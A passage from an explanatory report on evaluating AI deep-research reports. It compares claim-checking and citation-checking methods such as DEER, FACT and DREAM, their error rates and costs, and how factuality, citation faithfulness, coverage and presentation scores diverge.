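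The sentence about retraining drivers belongs in the last class, and DEER doesn't verify it. DEER's factuality rate is the share of supported claims within the first three classes, so a claim with no source doesn't lower that rate. It lowers a separate measure, evidence coverage, which is the share of all claims that fall into those three classes. Summaries and claims that need no source also lower evidence coverage, so a report with a long conclusion can lose points unfairly.

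When a claim has no citation of its own, finding the right earlier one is difficult. In a test on 131 such claims, the method found about 74% of the correct citations, and about 71% of those it selected were correct. A cruder method that collected every citation in a wide window around the claim found 93%, but only 56% of its selections were correct. Classifying the claims is also error-prone. The chosen model captured 91% of the claims that human annotators had extracted, but its F1 for classifying them was only 0.68.

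### What access to the source adds

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much seeing the source material helps a judge by giving the same model the same text twice, once with the source and once without. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

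In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained an error. Without the source article, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the sound ones, and balanced accuracy rose to 0.769.

Using a more capable judge did not make up for a missing source document. On 1,100 claims from eleven datasets, three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most capable judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, but every judge did far better with the document than any judge did without it.

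The study also tested how well Gemini finds errors on a different task, in which AI assistants had answered questions, described data or written summaries from supplied passages. Human annotators had marked 562 errors in 400 of the responses. Gemini's recall of these errors was 0.65 without the passages and 0.915 with them. The 0.565 and the 0.915 are different measures on different texts, so the gap between them isn't the effect of adding sources.

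The gain from 65% to 91.5% also depends on how the researchers matched the problems the judge flagged to the marked errors. They used a small language model to decide whether a flagged problem identified the error. When they instead counted an error as found if it overlapped with any text the judge had quoted, the judge found 95% of the errors without the passages and 92% with them. A judge that flags most of an answer will quote many of the errors by chance. The result for the 1,100 claims is more convincing because it requires no matching, only a comparison with human labels.

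These tasks resemble a single step of an evidence check more than the grading of a whole report. The texts are short, and the researchers know which source each one came from. A report draws on dozens of pages, and some of its claims depend on several of them. In the same study, providing the source document raised balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents only from 0.689 to 0.700. Adding every source to a ten-point prompt might therefore improve its scores little.

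Checking claims separately avoids much of this problem. When Kumar and colleagues showed the judge only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of the recall it had with the full source. Asking it to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint also cut false alarms by about 14%, with almost no loss of recall.

Even a good reference text is a poor replacement for the source. Giving the judge a correct, human-written summary along with the news article lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because it began to flag accurate sentences whose content was missing from the summary. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. Research reports are much more like summaries than like those questions, since two good reports can select different facts.

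A judge without sources may err in a different direction when it gives ten-point scores than when it lists faults. Kumar and colleagues asked such a judge for a list of faults, and it produced far too many. WebThinker's judges also had no sources, but they gave several systems an average of 7.7 for factuality, which suggests leniency. In both cases the judge lacks the evidence to decide, and the wording of the prompt probably influences whether it finds too many faults or too few.

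### How often the checkers are wrong, and what they cost

Du and colleagues compared FACT's verdicts with human verdicts on 100 pairs of a statement and a page. FACT matched 96% of the human "support" verdicts and 92% of the "not support" verdicts. Even if each group had 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the 92% figure would be about eight percentage points.

Those rates are good enough for comparing systems with clearly different accuracy, but they produce a noticeable number of false alarms. Suppose a report has 100 cited statements, ten of which lack support. The checker would flag about nine of the ten, plus about four of the 90 sound statements. More than a quarter of its warnings would be wrong, so an editor should read the cited page before deleting a claim.

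DEER's checker did worse on a test with real claims. Two people checked 100 claims by hand and found 82 supported and five unsupported. The other 13 presumably had pages they couldn't open, since their instructions include a category for that. The configuration that Han and colleagues chose for large-scale use was right on 77% of the remaining 87 claims, while answering "supported" every time would have been right on 94%.

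The published accuracy and F1 together imply that the checker rejected about 17 of the 82 supported claims. Its accuracy was higher, at 88.5%, on a set with many claims that the researchers had deliberately made false by changing numbers or reversing meanings. It therefore seems able to recognise clear falsehoods but too strict with supported claims. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their judge. When it disagreed with researchers, it usually called the claim fully supported. Citation rates from different checkers are therefore no more comparable than ten-point scores from different judges.

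Part of DEER's error comes from saving money. Its cheapest configuration gives the model only selected passages from a page, and the supporting sentence may be elsewhere on that page. The two reports that Han and colleagues annotated contained an average of 364 claims each, which gives an idea of the cost of checking a report.

| How DEER's checker reads the sources | F1 | Cost per 1,000 claims | Cost for 364 claims |
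|---|---|---|---|
| One claim at a time, full page | 87.3% | $12.84 | $4.67 |
| 20 claims at a time, full page | 91.6% | $3.46 | $1.26 |
| 20 claims at a time, selected passages | 87.3% | $0.95 | $0.35 |

These costs cover only judging whether sources support the claims, not extracting the claims. Checking claims in groups was cheaper and more accurate than checking them separately, perhaps because related claims help the model understand the page. Checking claims against full pages instead of selected passages costs about 90 cents more per report. That seems worthwhile for a report that someone will act on, but it adds up for a developer who grades thousands of drafts.

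Some checks may not need a language model. Kumar and colleagues also tested a small model that only determines whether one text follows from another. Given the source passages, it found 92.7% of the errors in the assistants' answers and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than Gemini. But on summaries that paraphrased their source, its balanced accuracy was 0.522, which is close to guessing. Reports are full of paraphrase, so it would probably perform poorly on them.

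### Pages that do not open and sources that are wrong

Some cited pages sit behind a paywall, block automated readers or no longer exist. How the evaluator treats these pages can change the result considerably. Suppose that of the bus report's 40 cited statements, 30 are supported by their cited pages, four are not, and six cite pages that won't open. The accuracy is 75% if the evaluator counts the six as failures and 88% if the evaluator leaves them out.

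Counting the six statements whose sources could not be retrieved as failures penalises a report for citing a subscription journal, but leaving them out rewards a report that invents web addresses. DEER partly avoids this problem by separately reporting the share of references that its program could retrieve. An evaluator could also ask someone with library access to check the six statements.

A fetch can also appear to succeed but return a login form, a cookie notice or a page that has changed since the report cited it. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar case by giving their judge a source from a different question. False alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 with no source to 20.9 with the wrong one.

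Even a perfect comparison of a claim with the right page shows only whether the page supports the claim, which is why the false claims in the earlier experiment didn't affect FACT's score. The page may be wrong, like the bus manufacturer's brochure, or out of date, like a January 2025 news article about a legal deadline that has since changed.

DREAM, by Ben Avraham and colleagues, checks claims without relying on their citations. A model turns each claim into a neutrally worded search query and compares the claim with the evidence the search finds, so it can also check claims that have no citation. DREAM scores citations separately by combining the share of claims that have a citation with the share of cited claims that the source supports.

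| Average over three benchmarks | Citation score | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.8 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 55.1 |

LangChain's system has the best citation score and the lowest factuality score. The citation score is the harmonic mean of two parts, so it is low whenever either part is low. Smolagents and Tongyi rarely link a claim to a source. LangChain does so more often, but the source frequently doesn't support the claim.

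These results show that neither score can replace the other. A report with few links may be mostly true, but its reader can't easily check it. The results don't show that citing sources makes a report less accurate, because they cover only three systems, each running on a different model.

Searching for independent evidence may confirm a wrong figure if many websites repeat it. The result also depends on which pages the search engine returns that day, and Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than an ordinary judge. Important claims are worth checking against both the cited page and independent sources, since the two checks detect different errors.

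### Why coverage needs its own score

An evidence check can test only what a report contains. The bus report never mentions that batteries lose range in cold weather, so there is no claim or source to check on that subject. Its citation accuracy would still be 85% if it had covered the subject with equally reliable citations.

Accuracy rates can rise when a report leaves out information. If an editor deletes the six statements that failed, citation accuracy rises from 85% to 100%. The report is more reliable, but it no longer compares the price of a battery bus with that of a diesel bus. If the editor instead deletes only the links from those statements, citation accuracy still rises to 100%, but claim groundedness stays at 65%, which is a good reason to report both measures.

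Counting supported statements reduces the incentive to delete statements, but it rewards length. DEER gives full marks for the amount of information once a report has 136 supported claims, whatever the question. A report could reach that number with details about chargers and still leave out the weather. Detecting that omission requires a list of what the question calls for, which a rubric provides.

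Chen and colleagues' revision study shows how far these qualities can diverge. They asked research systems to revise their own reports after one of three kinds of feedback: a request for missing content, a request to change the format, or a general instruction to reflect and revise. They measured coverage with expert-written rubrics, citation support by checking claims against the cited pages, and presentation with ten yes-or-no questions. The table shows some of the changes on the ResearchRubrics questions.

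| Change after one revision, in percentage points | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, general instruction | −5.2 | −55.6 | +4.6 |
| OpenAI, format request | −2.2 | −19.9 | +0.2 |
| LangChain, general instruction | +3.2 | −4.8 | 0.0 |
| DR Tulu, content request | −2.7 | −5.8 | −3.5 |

Perplexity's reports looked better after the revision even though their citation faithfulness fell sharply. Faithfulness fell mainly because 68% of the reports across the study's three question sets had no citations after the general instruction. A judge that ignores citations, as WebThinker's prompt allows, would not lower the score for missing citations.

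The three measures aren't completely independent. Coverage and citation faithfulness both fell after revision in 30 of 36 comparisons (four systems, three kinds of feedback and three sets of questions), but the size of one fall was a poor predictor of the size of the other. Citation faithfulness fell in 35 comparisons, and in 15 of those, presentation improved or stayed the same. Presentation scores started at about 90% or higher, so they had little room to rise.

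A single score could also lead a developer to choose the wrong remedy. Chen and colleagues had a separate model that was good at following instructions revise the reports. When the requests were to add missing content to OpenAI's reports, coverage rose by 5.1 points with the separate model but fell by 3.7 without it, and presentation rose by 1.0 point with it but fell by 3.5 without it. Citation faithfulness, however, fell by 30.4 points with the separate model, compared with 22.2 without it.
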